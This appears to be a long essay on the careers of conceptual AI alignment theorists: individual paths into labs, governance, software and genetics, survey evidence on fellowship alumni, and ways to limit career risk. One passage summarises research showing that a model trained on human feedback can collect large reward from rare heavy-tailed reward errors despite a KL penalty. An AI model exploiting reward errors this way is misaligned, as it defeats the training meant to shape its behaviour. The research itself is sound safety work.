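Employers may also find taste harder to assess as AI improves. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on its written taste test. They averaged 64.2, almost the same as those who exceeded expectations, who averaged 64.4. Mentors ranked only three of the 24. If applicants can get top marks by misusing AI, and some go undetected, selectors have more reason to rely on people who have watched a candidate work. In MATS's alumni survey, 21 respondents said the programme had provided them with a mentor's reference.

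Teichman's interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI takes over routine work. A theorist who retrained as a junior experimenter, the most obvious way to become employable, would be training for a job that employers expect to become scarcer. The more senior jobs that they expect to grow in number go mostly to people who already have good judgement and a colleague who can confirm it.

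## Where have former theorists gone?

Some people who did conceptual alignment theory have explained publicly, mostly on LessWrong, what they did next and why. The eight whose paths are easiest to follow moved into frontier labs, AI governance, conference organising, software and human genetics, or continued doing theory with less secure funding. These accounts are better evidence of which moves are possible than of how common each one is, because people who write such posts may be unusual. Most of them also had an organisation paying for their theoretical work, unlike theorists on short grants.

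### Frontier labs and evaluation

Evan Hubinger worked at OpenAI, spent three years as a research fellow at MIRI, and joined Anthropic as a safety researcher in early 2023. Hubinger found the latest language models alarming and wanted to be closer to them, but had no particular complaint about MIRI. Hubinger planned to split the new job between theory and experiments and to remain at MIRI as a research associate.

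Anthropic took little risk in hiring Hubinger. People there had recently worked with Hubinger on a paper, and John Teichman's interviewees trusted their own experience of working with a candidate more than any other evidence. Hubinger had also worked at a lab before, and MATS names Hubinger as a typical Connector. By September 2026, Hubinger was leading Anthropic's alignment science work, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

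When a reader asked for criticism of MIRI, Hubinger said that it should hire more researchers and that its hiring standard was too high. So MIRI, the field's main employer, had few openings even while it was still paying for theory.

Thomas Kwa took longer to reach a lab, and his path is better documented. He studied computer science at Caltech, according to his METR staff page. He worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, full-time until March and quarter-time after that. His EA Forum profile lists his position at MIRI as research contractor, so he had an organisation's support but probably not an employee's job security.

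Thomas Kwa described his year on a MIRI research team in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a conversation with the LessWrong users Bird Concept and Raemon. The team began with three people and grew to six. They first tried to describe the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its alignment doesn't, then moved on to idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Nate Soares of MIRI mentored them for about four hours a day, one week in every six. For most of the year, they would choose a problem, find after a few days or months that it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it.

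Kwa felt that the team learned very little from the directions it abandoned. He was disappointed with the output and blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and difficulty communicating with Soares. Peter Barnett had a master's degree, though in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. Late in the project, the researcher Buck Shlegeris pointed out many problems, and Kwa said he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

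Secrecy also left the team with little to show. Soares worried that his ideas might help people build more capable AI, so he kept most of them from the team, and the team couldn't release the ones he did share without his approval. Because the purpose of the project was to learn to think as Soares did, before team members shared an idea of their own, they had to work out how much of it came from his. This took so long that they had a strong incentive to publish nothing. A theorist in that position builds even less of a track record than one who posts on a forum.

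Kwa thought he had learned to reason more concretely about how minds work. He was also convinced that research experience is an asset people build up over time. He wanted better feedback in his next projects, and advertised for collaborators with a doctorate related to computer science or two papers at leading machine-learning conferences.

One line of Kwa's theoretical work did become a credential. In May 2023, while he was at MIRI part-time, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* appeared on LessWrong, and Kwa's LessWrong profile includes it among his posts. It concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises the measure. Suppose a score equals the true value of something plus an error that is independent of it:

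score = value + error

Someone then selects only the cases with extremely high scores. If large errors are rare enough, those cases also have high value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are fairly common, nearly all the extreme scores come from error, and the selected cases have no more true value than average.

Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso later applied this kind of argument to how companies train language models on human feedback. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, hoping to stop it from exploiting errors in the reward. They showed that the penalty may fail when these errors are heavy-tailed, because a model can collect enormous reward from rare errors while hardly changing its overall behaviour. According to ML Anthology, an index of papers, the work appeared in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning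 conference. It went from a forum post to the conference in less than two years, compared with the nine years it took the result on Löb's theorem and cooperation to reach the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

After MIRI, Kwa did interpretability research through MATS and then joined METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. He was the first of 25 authors on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper that was the source of a widely shared graph of how quickly AI is progressing. In 2026, after about 1.7 years at METR, he left for OpenAI to measure and model recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. He had seven interviews for the job. The manager who recruited him already knew him through an effective altruism group at Stanford.

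Some people object to safety researchers working at frontier labs. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Commenters on Kwa's announcement argued that a better model of recursive self-improvement would mainly help OpenAI achieve it, and one friend publicly pressed him to quit.

Kwa accepted part of this. He thought his work could easily do more harm than good if the team couldn't publish something meaningful within four to six months, and he had drafted a list of conditions under which he should leave. He also recommended METR over OpenAI and Anthropic for the average research engineer who wants to do good. Hubinger had considered a similar problem in 2023. He acknowledged that Anthropic's work on more capable models adds to competition between labs, but judged that being able to study those models and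 influence other labs could justify the risk.

A job at OpenAI or Anthropic impresses technology companies, but because of the dispute, it may lower a theorist's standing with some of the people who used to fund and recommend them.

### Moves into governance

Peter Barnett worked on the same MIRI project as Kwa and later moved out of theory but stayed at MIRI. According to MIRI's Technical Governance Team page, he has a master's degree in physics from the University of Otago and has published research on quantum optics and quantum fluids. He was in the first MATS cohort and then studied how AI systems can learn what people want at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group in Berkeley. He joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on technical alignment and now studies what regulators can and can't learn from evaluations of AI models.

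Barnett can't have moved to MIRI's governance team before February 2024, when Lisa Thiergart founded it. By then he had worked at MIRI for more than a year, so he didn't have to explain an unfamiliar research project to a stranger, find new referees or live on savings while he looked for work.

The team has hired people with varied backgrounds. Aaron Scher has a degree in psychology, and David Abecassis was the lead designer of the video game *Teamfight Tactics*. Governance may therefore suit theorists who write clearly but don't want to become engineers. However, all four people on the team's page had been to university and through MATS, so none of them had only forum posts to recommend them. Thiergart had also mentored Abecassis at MATS before he joined.

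Adam Shimi, who ran Refine at Conjecture, has also turned to arguing publicly about what governments and companies should do. He wrote *The Compendium* with Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti. *The Compendium* argues that the race to build superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Leahy and Alfour founded Conjecture, so here too the new work grew out of an existing working relationship.

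### When MIRI closed its theory team

MIRI, Barnett's employer, was expanding its governance work while it shut down its best-known theoretical work. In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they became increasingly pessimistic about its chances of producing significant results in time.

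MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that raised its own restricted funds while MIRI handled the legal and financial side. They decided against both, although they praised the team's work. In the discussion that followed, a MIRI staff member explained that the leadership as a whole didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but still considered its existence a good thing.

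This resembles the capital loss that Gary Becker described for workers with specific training. The researchers had the same skills in July as in June, but their main employer no longer wanted to pay for those skills. Scher joined the governance team that July.

Readers disagreed about how bad this was. One asked how the researchers would eat. Another had drafted an open letter opposing the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team, because an organisation devoted to agent foundations could raise its own money and set its own agenda. That reader was helping to find a charity to handle the team's funds and expected the arrangement to work for most of the team. But the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a common agenda, so the most likely short-term result was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers.

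Abram Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* in August 2024, a little over a month after losing his job. He reported that the decision process, followed by grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that he had still not found funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly as before, so he took their advice and opened a Patreon account, where supporters can pay him monthly.

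Demski didn't expect Patreon to become his main income, but he preferred it in principle to repeatedly justifying his work in grant applications. At first his highest tier was $50 a month. He would have needed 100 patrons at that level to earn $60,000 a year, and few researchers in the field have that many close readers. Commenters persuaded him to add higher tiers, and someone soon signed up for $500 a month.

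He also wanted to work more openly. Years of secretive research at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out, and he thought secrecy had slowed the work by cutting off feedback. In spring 2025 he led a project with four mentees at AI Safety Camp, a programme where volunteers do research in teams. Two of them co-authored a paper with him on trust between agents, and he has since published another. MATS now lists him as an independent researcher. He still works on agent foundations, now funded by grants and donations instead of a salary.

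### Refine's participants and the organisers

Some theorists stay close to the subject by building organisations and events for other theorists. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is the clearest example among Refine's five participants. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference on the mathematics of agency at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Iliad organised it, and also ran the conferences for which Demski wrote his two papers on trust.

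The conference was planned for about 35 people. Organising such events gives a theorist experience with budgets, deadlines and other people's needs, which working alone on research seldom does. A university host also brings the field closer to academics who can write recommendation letters. But a community of this size can support only a few organisers, and it relies on many of the same funders as the theorists it serves.

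Two other Refine participants went into similar work. Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a small agent foundations organisation, and Linda Linsefors has helped to run AI Safety Camp. The Alignment Forum's *Refine* page, edited by Ruby and Bagiński, lists posts by Paul Bricman and Chin Ze Shen from the programme and the months around it, but readers can learn little from them about how either has earned a living since. Three of the five therefore kept working in or around alignment, though Linsefors was already in the field before Refine and probably didn't need the programme to continue.

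### Richard Möhn's four years

Richard Möhn tried to become an alignment researcher without ever having an employer like MIRI. His *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is an unusually complete account of that attempt, in which he goes through his mistakes without blaming anyone else.

Möhn finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2014 with very good grades. In April 2016 he became a research student at Kagoshima University, where he ran experiments on interrupting AI systems as they learned. He also spent much of that year trying to get a job or internship at an alignment organisation. When the year ended, he took part-time work to support himself.

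For most of the next two years he tried to impress particular employers. He began implementing an algorithm for making decisions under uncertainty, hoping that BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk, would hire him. He applied to Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break hard questions into easier ones, and improved one of its programs even though it turned him down. Each application took him up to a week.

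Möhn left the part-time job at the end of 2018 because Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had agreed to fund him. The money covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, or about $45,000 in total, from which he had to pay his own social insurance and save for periods without income. He first wrote a program based on Christiano's idea that a person could answer a hard question with the help of simulated copies of themselves. Later he listed 23 possible research projects and chose one about what happens when the human overseer in a training scheme makes mistakes. He then studied machine learning for the third time and ran experiments.

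Christiano didn't continue the funding. The LTFF and another fund associated with effective altruism rejected Möhn's applications, and he knew of no other promising source. He had received research funding for less than a fifth of his four years.

Möhn drew a diagram of what an independent alignment researcher needs and how the parts depend on one another. His explanation of it includes these links:

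- funding → time → study → knowledge → results → funding
- funding and time → travel → relationships → funding
- relationships → results

The arrows form loops. In one, money buys time to study, study makes good results more likely, and good results attract more money. A researcher with money can also travel to meet people, who may suggest ideas, collaborate or recommend the researcher to a funder. A lack of money has the opposite effect at each step. Möhn thought that more funding would have unblocked all the loops.

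In Möhn's last few months as a researcher, AI Safety Camp accepted him for its 2020 event in Toronto and chose his proposal as one of its team projects. The camp could have given him results, collaborators and a reason for funders to reconsider. But he couldn't find the money to support himself during the camp, from March to May. He also lived far from the main research centres and, for family reasons, didn't want to move, so he had few other chances to meet anyone who might have vouched for him.

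At first, Möhn thought his biggest strategic mistake had been pursuing results and jobs from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. Nine months later, he thought that projects might have been fine if they had all been in one area, with each building on the last. He also wondered whether he should have chosen programming language theory, which already interested him, over machine learning, which had seemed more relevant.

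The two explanations imply different remedies, and one case isn't enough to choose between them. Möhn's diagram suggests a third possibility, that either plan would have worked with two years of steady income. Replying to Linsefors in the comments, he said that a patient mentor with time for a weekly call would have been a great help in 2016. He later added that the mentor should have told him to study whatever he liked. Linsefors, who was interviewing people in similar positions, guessed that most would quit after a few years unless they got better support.

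When he stopped, Möhn considered spending three months on his machine-learning skills and then applying for engineering jobs that might lead him back to alignment. But the Covid pandemic had just begun and he didn't want to risk his income, so he looked for a software engineering job right away and got one in 2020. He had always liked knowing whether a program worked, whereas in research he constantly doubted whether he was doing anything useful. That winter he coordinated applications for the next AI Safety Camp.

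Möhn isn't a typical conceptual theorist. He wrote a lot of code, and he thought he knew more than most young alignment researchers about software development and professional work, but less about mathematics and research. That mix of skills made him a much better fit for a software company than for an alignment grant. A theorist with the opposite strengths would have found the same move much harder.

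Leaving doesn't have to be permanent. One reader who responded to Möhn had decided around 2004 that they weren't cut out for alignment research. They later started a doctorate, dropped out in 2011 because their wife was ill and they needed better pay, and became a software engineer at a startup. The work went well and gave them confidence. In 2017 they returned to alignment as an unpaid hobby while supporting themselves as a programmer.

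### From logic to genetics

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen left alignment research because he had come to doubt that anyone alive could solve the problem. Writing as TsviBT, he has advised theorists to keep lines of retreat open, among other things. According to Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he has an honours degree in mathematics from the University of Chicago and was on leave from a doctorate in logic at the University of California, Berkeley. Before joining MIRI full-time in June 2017, he collaborated on "Logical Induction", one of MIRI's best-known results, which shows how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved.

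According to Mother Jones (2026), one former theorist concluded after seven years at MIRI that he wasn't smart enough to work out how to make advanced AI safe, and he doubts that anyone is. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advocate editing the genes of human embryos. He hopes some of the resulting children would be intelligent enough to solve alignment. Every developed country prohibits or tightly restricts such editing, and many scientists and ethicists object to it.

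The plan depends on advanced AI arriving after those children have grown up, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that it may well come sooner. He still has the goal that brought him to MIRI, though his daily work is almost entirely different.

His funding request, Manifund's *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, says that he started with no track record on similar projects and was living on "meager personal savings". But he had been preparing for about three years by reading about the field, writing, meeting people and raising money for others, so he must have begun while he was still at MIRI. Early in 2025 he finished a book-length review of possible methods.

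According to Benson-Tilsen's Manifund account, donors made 24 contributions totaling $106,502 over roughly ten months. Half were for about $200 or less, and a single donation of $75,000 made up 70% of the total. Before that donation, about nine months of fundraising had raised about $28,000. The hypothetical theorist in the two-grant example would have spent $27,000 on living costs alone in that time, and Benson-Tilsen also had events to pay for.

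Donors gave to Benson-Tilsen's project partly because they knew him. Austin Chen, who approved the project for the site, mentioned his track record among rationalists, the community around LessWrong. Another supporter vouched for his integrity. Rafe Kennedy, who gave $7,000, admitted relying heavily on Benson-Tilsen's judgement about the technical side and praised his earlier writing on how to compare long-term plans. His reputation helped persuade these donors, who fund both genetics and alignment, though it would mean little to a genetics company.

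He has since built a record in the new field. The project's first summit, in June 2025, drew more than 100 scientists, entrepreneurs, parents and enthusiasts, and he scheduled another for June 2026. Organising these events introduces him to geneticists, who can judge his work without knowing anything about MIRI.

### Did the theory help them move?

Hubinger, Kwa and Barnett found work through organisations or people who already knew them. Hubinger had collaborated with Anthropic, Barnett stayed with the same employer, and OpenAI's hiring manager had met Kwa years earlier. Hubinger and Barnett went straight from one job to the next. Möhn had to look for work after his funding ran out, and Demski, though far better known than Möhn, lost research time to looking for work.

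It is harder to tell whether former theorists got these jobs because of their theory work or their earlier credentials. Kwa and Barnett offer a partial test because they spent much of the same year on the same project. By Kwa's account it produced no impressive research, so its results are probably not why METR hired him or MIRI moved Barnett. Both had studied a technical subject at university and completed MATS, and Barnett had published in physics. Kwa later published a NeurIPS paper that grew out of theory, though of a kind that ordinary machine-learning researchers could evaluate.

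The test has an obvious weakness, because MIRI hired few people and an employer in the field may have treated a year there as a sign of ability, whatever the project produced. People able enough to get into Caltech, MATS and MIRI might also have found good jobs without help from any of them.

Theory probably did help Hubinger, since Anthropic let a researcher known for conceptual work keep doing it about half the time. Benson-Tilsen's years of theory gave him the reputation that attracted donors, but his knowledge of logic was little use in his new subject. Möhn got his software job mainly with skills he had before he met Christiano.

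Theory therefore seems to have helped these people only with employers and donors who already cared about advanced AI. None of them describes persuading a stranger in another industry to pay for their ability to frame a vague problem or find holes in a plan, though those skills may be useful there. Möhn comes closest to a theorist with no degree, papers or engineering experience, but he had a degree and could program.

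| Person | Before the move | How theory paid | What came next | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | OpenAI, then three years at MIRI | Salary | Safety research at Anthropic | Earlier lab work and a paper with Anthropic |
| Thomas Kwa | Computer science at Caltech, then a year at MIRI | Contract | MATS, METR, then OpenAI | Experimental work, papers and a hiring manager who knew him |
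| Peter Barnett | Master's and papers in physics, then at least a year at MIRI | Salary | MIRI's governance team | A new team at the same employer |
| Adam Shimi | Ran Refine at Conjecture | Salary | Public writing on AI policy | Colleagues from Conjecture |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Three months at Refine | Stipend | Agent foundations conferences | Contacts among theorists |
| Abram Demski | MIRI until mid-2024 | Salary, then grants and donations | Independent agent foundations research | Reputation in the field and savings |
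| Richard Möhn | Bachelor's in computer science, then four years of attempts | Part-time work and nine months of funding | Software engineering | Programming skills and a degree |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Mathematics degree, unfinished doctorate, then seven years at MIRI | Salary | Berkeley Genomics Project | Savings, three years of preparation and donors who knew him |

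## How often does this path end well?

No published survey seems to have followed the careers of grant-funded alignment theorists, so nobody knows what share of them end up in secure work that they want. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers the traits and views of about 125 alignment researchers, but not their careers. The nearest evidence is one rough check on LTFF grantees and some data on training programme participants, most of whom probably ran experiments rather than working on theory.

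Most of these sources also count people as successes if they still work on AI safety. This measure includes a theorist who writes posts while running out of savings, but excludes one who left for a well-paid software job they enjoy.

### Twenty-three grants

For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched the web for the results of 23 grants the fund had made at least two years earlier. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, and six had gone worse. Sempere found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money. The success rate was therefore between 48% and 74%, depending on how those six went.

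Sempere first assumed that silence from grantees meant failure, but after contacting some of them, learned that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to have much better results, which is discouraging for newcomers.

These figures are weak evidence about careers, because the grants also paid for things like YouTube videos and a community centre in Moscow, and Sempere judged each project, not what the grantee did next.

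### Who answers MATS's surveys

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on alignment and 29% were researching it independently, so 78%, or about 56 people, were in the field.

The response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, so about 85 didn't reply. If none of those 85 were still in the field, the true share was 56/157, or 36%. If all of them were, it was (56 + 85)/157, or 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't tell from the survey where in that range the true share falls. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely to be in the field as those who did, the share was about 57%.

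Some of the 56 may also have been less secure than they sound. "Independent" can mean living on the short grants that a theorist might hope to escape. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and had tried short grants but found them "too stressful". Another was working with MIRI's agent foundations team, which left MIRI that June. A one-time survey would count that person as employed even if the job ended a few weeks later.

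MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. It warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. Its employer figures for individual cohorts are hard to reconcile with its summary, so they are best ignored.

Two other sources estimate that about 80% of fellowship alumni work in the field. MATS gave that figure in a recruitment notice for the share of its pre-2025 alumni working on AI safety or security, but didn't explain how it got the number. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reached a similar figure from the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety and told a reader that the count involved some "eyeballing". People who moved from one fellowship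 to another could count as still in the field, and 11% of the 647 had done another fellowship afterwards.

These figures agree with the 78% from 2024, but they may all be too high because people who have left the field are less likely to answer a survey from MATS or to keep an old fellowship on their LinkedIn profile. Clay estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni.

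MATS's extension programme is closer to working on short grants. In spring 2024, 36 people continued their research for four months, generally with their own funding from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy, another large funder. About five months after the programme ended, MATS heard from 18 of them. Six were doing independent research, four were pursuing doctorates and three had no work. Most had hoped to join an established safety organisation, and MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and done so. It attributed the unemployment partly to weak backup plans and gaps in technical skill.

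This table shows how far the people who weren't traced could move each result.

| Source | People traced | Reported result | Possible range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 of about 157 | 78% in alignment | 36% to 90% |
| Clay, LinkedIn profiles | A third to a half of alumni | About 80% in AI safety | 27% to 93% |
| MATS, extension programme | 18 of 36 | 17% without work | 8% to 58% |

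### How MATS alumni differ from lone theorists

Even a complete survey of MATS alumni wouldn't give the success rate for theorists working alone, because the people MATS admits might have done well without it. MATS chooses its fellows from a large pool, and *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd, describes some tangible research output as practically a requirement for getting in.

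Everyone who reported their education in the 2024 survey had at least a bachelor's degree, so the results give no direct evidence about theorists without one, who are likely to have the most trouble moving to another job. Nearly a third of respondents would have attended without a stipend, which suggests quite a few had savings or other support.

Fellows also get help that lone grantees have to find themselves. In the 2024 survey, 72% said that mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 63% had met a research collaborator there. One respondent described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they met at MATS made it bearable. In the 2025 survey, 30 people said the programme had strengthened their CV and 24 mentioned professional connections.

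Their research was different too. *Why I funded PIBBSS* estimates that about half of the technical research MATS supports is applied. The other half includes agent foundations, but also interpretability and tests of what models can do, which both usually involve experiments. A fellow who spends three months on either leaves with code and results to show an employer.

All these differences probably make MATS's figures too optimistic for lone theorists. But a theorist with a degree, a mentor and a few collaborators may not differ much from the people MATS surveyed.

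### Programmes that mix theory and experiments

AI Safety Camp, which accepted Richard Möhn's project in 2020, has hosted both kinds of research. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. In a survey that about 10% of participants answered, four of 24 people (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Arb Research also looked up 101 participants from three camps, whether or not they had answered, and found eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. If nobody who skipped the survey had changed direction, the survey's figure would fall to 1.6%.

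The 16.7% and 7.9% figures come from different groups and use different definitions, so the gap between them isn't a precise measure of bias. It still suggests that relying on volunteers' answers can make a programme look about twice as successful as a search covering all participants would. Arb Research looked for people with no earlier publications on AI who published after the camp, which doesn't show whether they could earn a living. It also didn't separate theorists from experimenters.

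PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a more promising place to look for theorists. Its summer fellowship brings researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety. Of its 18 fellows in 2023, one studied agents that can modify their own goals and another tried to design an algorithm for a branch of decision theory, while others ran experiments on language models. PIBBSS lists several places its fellows went next, including other fellowships, safety organisations and university teaching, but not how many went to each.

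PIBBSS's other reports have the same gap. For 2022, it judged that 6 to 10 of its 20 fellows had made interesting progress and that the programme had made a significant difference to 12. For 2024, it described a few successes, such as a fellow who received a postdoctoral offer, and reserved its full report for funders. Fellows are typically finishing a doctorate or already have one, so many can return to an academic career if they can't make a career in alignment.

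Anyone could sort the roughly 50 projects from these three years into theory and experiments, then look up what each fellow did next. That would be an easy first comparison, but it would still leave out people without degrees.

### Why personal accounts mislead

Personal accounts fill some of the gap, but successful theorists are much easier to find than unsuccessful ones because they have staff pages, papers and colleagues who mention them. Someone who wants to know how theorists fare will usually start with names they recognise, and most of those people stayed.

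People who leave also have little reason to write about it. A farewell post won't bring them funding, its readers are no longer their colleagues, and a new employer may come across it. Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* is a rare example of such a post. Of the eight people whose paths are easiest to follow, he is the only one who left for an ordinary job.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 40 of 100 theorists do well and 60 do badly. Someone searching online finds 24 of those who do well, because most of them are still active, but only six of those who do badly. Of these 30 people, 80% do well, although the true rate is 40%.

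Some of the theorists who left without writing about it are probably happy. One who found a good job at a software company and stopped reading LessWrong would be as hard to trace as one who spent a year unemployed. So it would be wrong to count all the missing people as failures, and reading more accounts by people who stayed won't make up for the missing ones.

### The smallest useful study

A study of about 60 theorists would give a rough rate if the researchers chose them from funders' records and traced nearly all of them. They could take everyone who received a first individual grant from the LTFF for conceptual theory between 2019 and 2023, including people nobody has heard from since. Two people should separately sort the grant descriptions into theory and experiments before looking up any outcomes, so that later success can't influence the sorting. If half of the 60 had done well,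 the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. If there are fewer than 60 such grantees, the study should include them all.

Tracing people matters more than adding names. The range that missing people leave is exactly as wide as their share of the group, so a survey that misses 54% leaves a gap of 54 points whether it has 72 replies or 7,000. Tracing 54 of the 60 would reduce the gap to 10 points. The researchers could pay people to answer a short form, and search public records for those who don't. They would need to ask:

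- what the person was living on one, three and five years after the first grant, and how long that income was expected to last;
- how many months they had spent without income;
- which degrees, papers and engineering experience they had before the grant;
- whether they chose to leave theory, and who helped them find their next job;
- whether they would accept the first grant again.

They should also decide in advance what counts as ending well. One reasonable definition is that, three years after the first grant, the person has at least a year of secure income from work they prefer to the job they would otherwise have taken. They should record separately whether the person has stayed in alignment.

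The best comparison group would be people the LTFF funded in the same years to run experiments, matched as closely as possible on education and earlier jobs. That would help show whether theory is especially risky for a career or whether short grants are risky for everyone. With 60 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points, so the study would probably detect a gap of 30 points but could easily miss one of 10.

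To learn whether accepting a grant was better than not getting one, researchers would need to follow applicants whom the fund narrowly rejected. They could also follow applicants whom MATS rejected, because Kidd says that many of them are very proficient and have no better option than independent research, which is worse for them than MATS.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) tracked employment in American science without a survey by linking university payment data to tax records. They studied people in laboratories with a single major grant from the National Institutes of Health, and compared changes in employment with and without an interruption in funding. A gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that someone was not working in the United States by three percentage points, a 40% increase. Alignment theorists on individual grants live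 in many countries and have no university payroll to link to, so a questionnaire is more realistic for them.

A funder shouldn't collect the answers itself, because grantees who may need to apply again have a reason to sound successful. It could send out the invitations and let an outside researcher keep the replies. Sempere kept the individual assessments private because a public verdict of failure could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because some of the verdicts might be wrong. Even anonymous tables could identify people in a field this small. There may be only one theorist who left a logic doctorate, held three grants and now works at a bank, so the researcher would have to merge the smallest categories before publishing.

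## What reduces the risk, and when is it worth taking?

A theorist can do a lot to limit the harm from failure, even though they can't look up the odds of success. Precautions take anywhere from weeks to years, and different ones suit different people.

### Learning something portable first

Andrew Critch, who proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, thinks junior researchers should focus on learning before they try to contribute. He advises them to get into a good AI graduate programme and choose work that fills gaps in their own understanding, without pretending that it already makes AI safer. They can start asking how useful their research is to others once they know enough to produce something useful.

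In *The career and the community* (2019), Richard Ngo argued that most effective altruists should spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital, often outside the movement's own organisations. Ngo's reasons were that the best mentors for most skills work elsewhere, ordinary jobs often pay enough to save, and people usually achieve much less in their first jobs than later. Ngo guessed that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become worth more to an employer than they cost, but called the guess "very uninformed". Ngo also warned that many people keep collecting career capital and never use it.

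One reader of Critch's advice had met people who absorbed material easily but were lost when they had to find a problem nobody had written about. In an essay criticising the usual emphasis on career capital, Adekoya, Tan and B. write that people in theoretical mathematics and physics may do their best work young. They also worry that people who leave to build career capital will change their goals and not come back. That would be a loss for the field, but hardly a career failure for someone who finds a well-paid job and likes it.

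This strategy can delay full-time theory by several years. It best suits people in their early twenties who have no degree or engineering experience and don't yet live on grants. Someone six years into theory can get some of the same benefits from a year or two in an ordinary job. *I'm glad I joined an experienced 20 person organization* is by someone who considered independent alignment research but joined the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and who tentatively concluded the next year that this had been the right choice, without knowing how the research would have gone.

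### Theory in the evenings

Steve Byrnes, a physicist in Boston, took up AI safety as a hobby in 2019. In *Changing the world through slack & hobbies* (2022), Byrnes recalls reading and writing LessWrong posts in the little time left over from a full-time job and two young children. The usual advice would have been to apply for safety jobs or return to graduate school, but Byrnes had high living expenses and didn't want to move. The posts led to a grant for a year of full-time research. Byrnes kept the job until the grant was in place, so there was no gap in income.

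Byrnes's alignment research slowed down during a job designing laser sensors for self-driving cars, which was so absorbing that Byrnes kept thinking about it in the evenings and in the shower. The research went faster when Byrnes worked on military navigation software, which Byrnes found much less interesting.

A software engineer who read the post had tried doing research as a hobby and failed, because the job left too little energy and the paper they picked turned out not to be central to AI safety. They then negotiated a raise, kept expenses low and saved enough to quit and try full-time. They advised trying the hobby route first and, if it fails, saving enough for at least three months of full-time research. They thought six months would probably be enough and more than twelve unnecessary.

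A commenter on a draft of Byrnes's post pointed out another danger. People never try very hard at a side project, so they can always excuse its lack of success, and some continue for years with a project they would have dropped after a serious full-time attempt. Byrnes replied that hobbyists should start something else, since they owe nobody a result.

Doing theory part-time takes evenings and weekends but hardly any money, so it is the cheapest way to find out whether one likes the work. It fits people who already have a decent job with predictable hours, but a theorist without a degree may only find tiring, badly paid work.

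### Paused degrees, yearly papers and co-authors

A student who wants to try theory can often take a leave of absence instead of withdrawing. The student risks little if the university confirms in writing the return date and what will happen to their funding. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* suggests that starting a doctorate is sometimes worthwhile even without finishing it, because impressive papers can serve the same purpose as the degree. That may be true for someone who has written such papers. An undergraduate with only a year left should usually finish, because lacking a first degree rules out far more jobs and courses than lacking a doctorate.

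Theorists who have left university can still turn each year's work into one piece that an outsider can judge, such as a replication of a published experiment or a proof written for mathematicians who have never heard of alignment. If this takes eight weeks, it uses about a sixth of the working year. Transformer reports that the time needed to write papers especially deters safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. But theorists who already turn their ideas into code or theorems, as *AGI safety career advice* recommends, will have done much of the work. Those who write informal essays will find it harder, and probably need it more.

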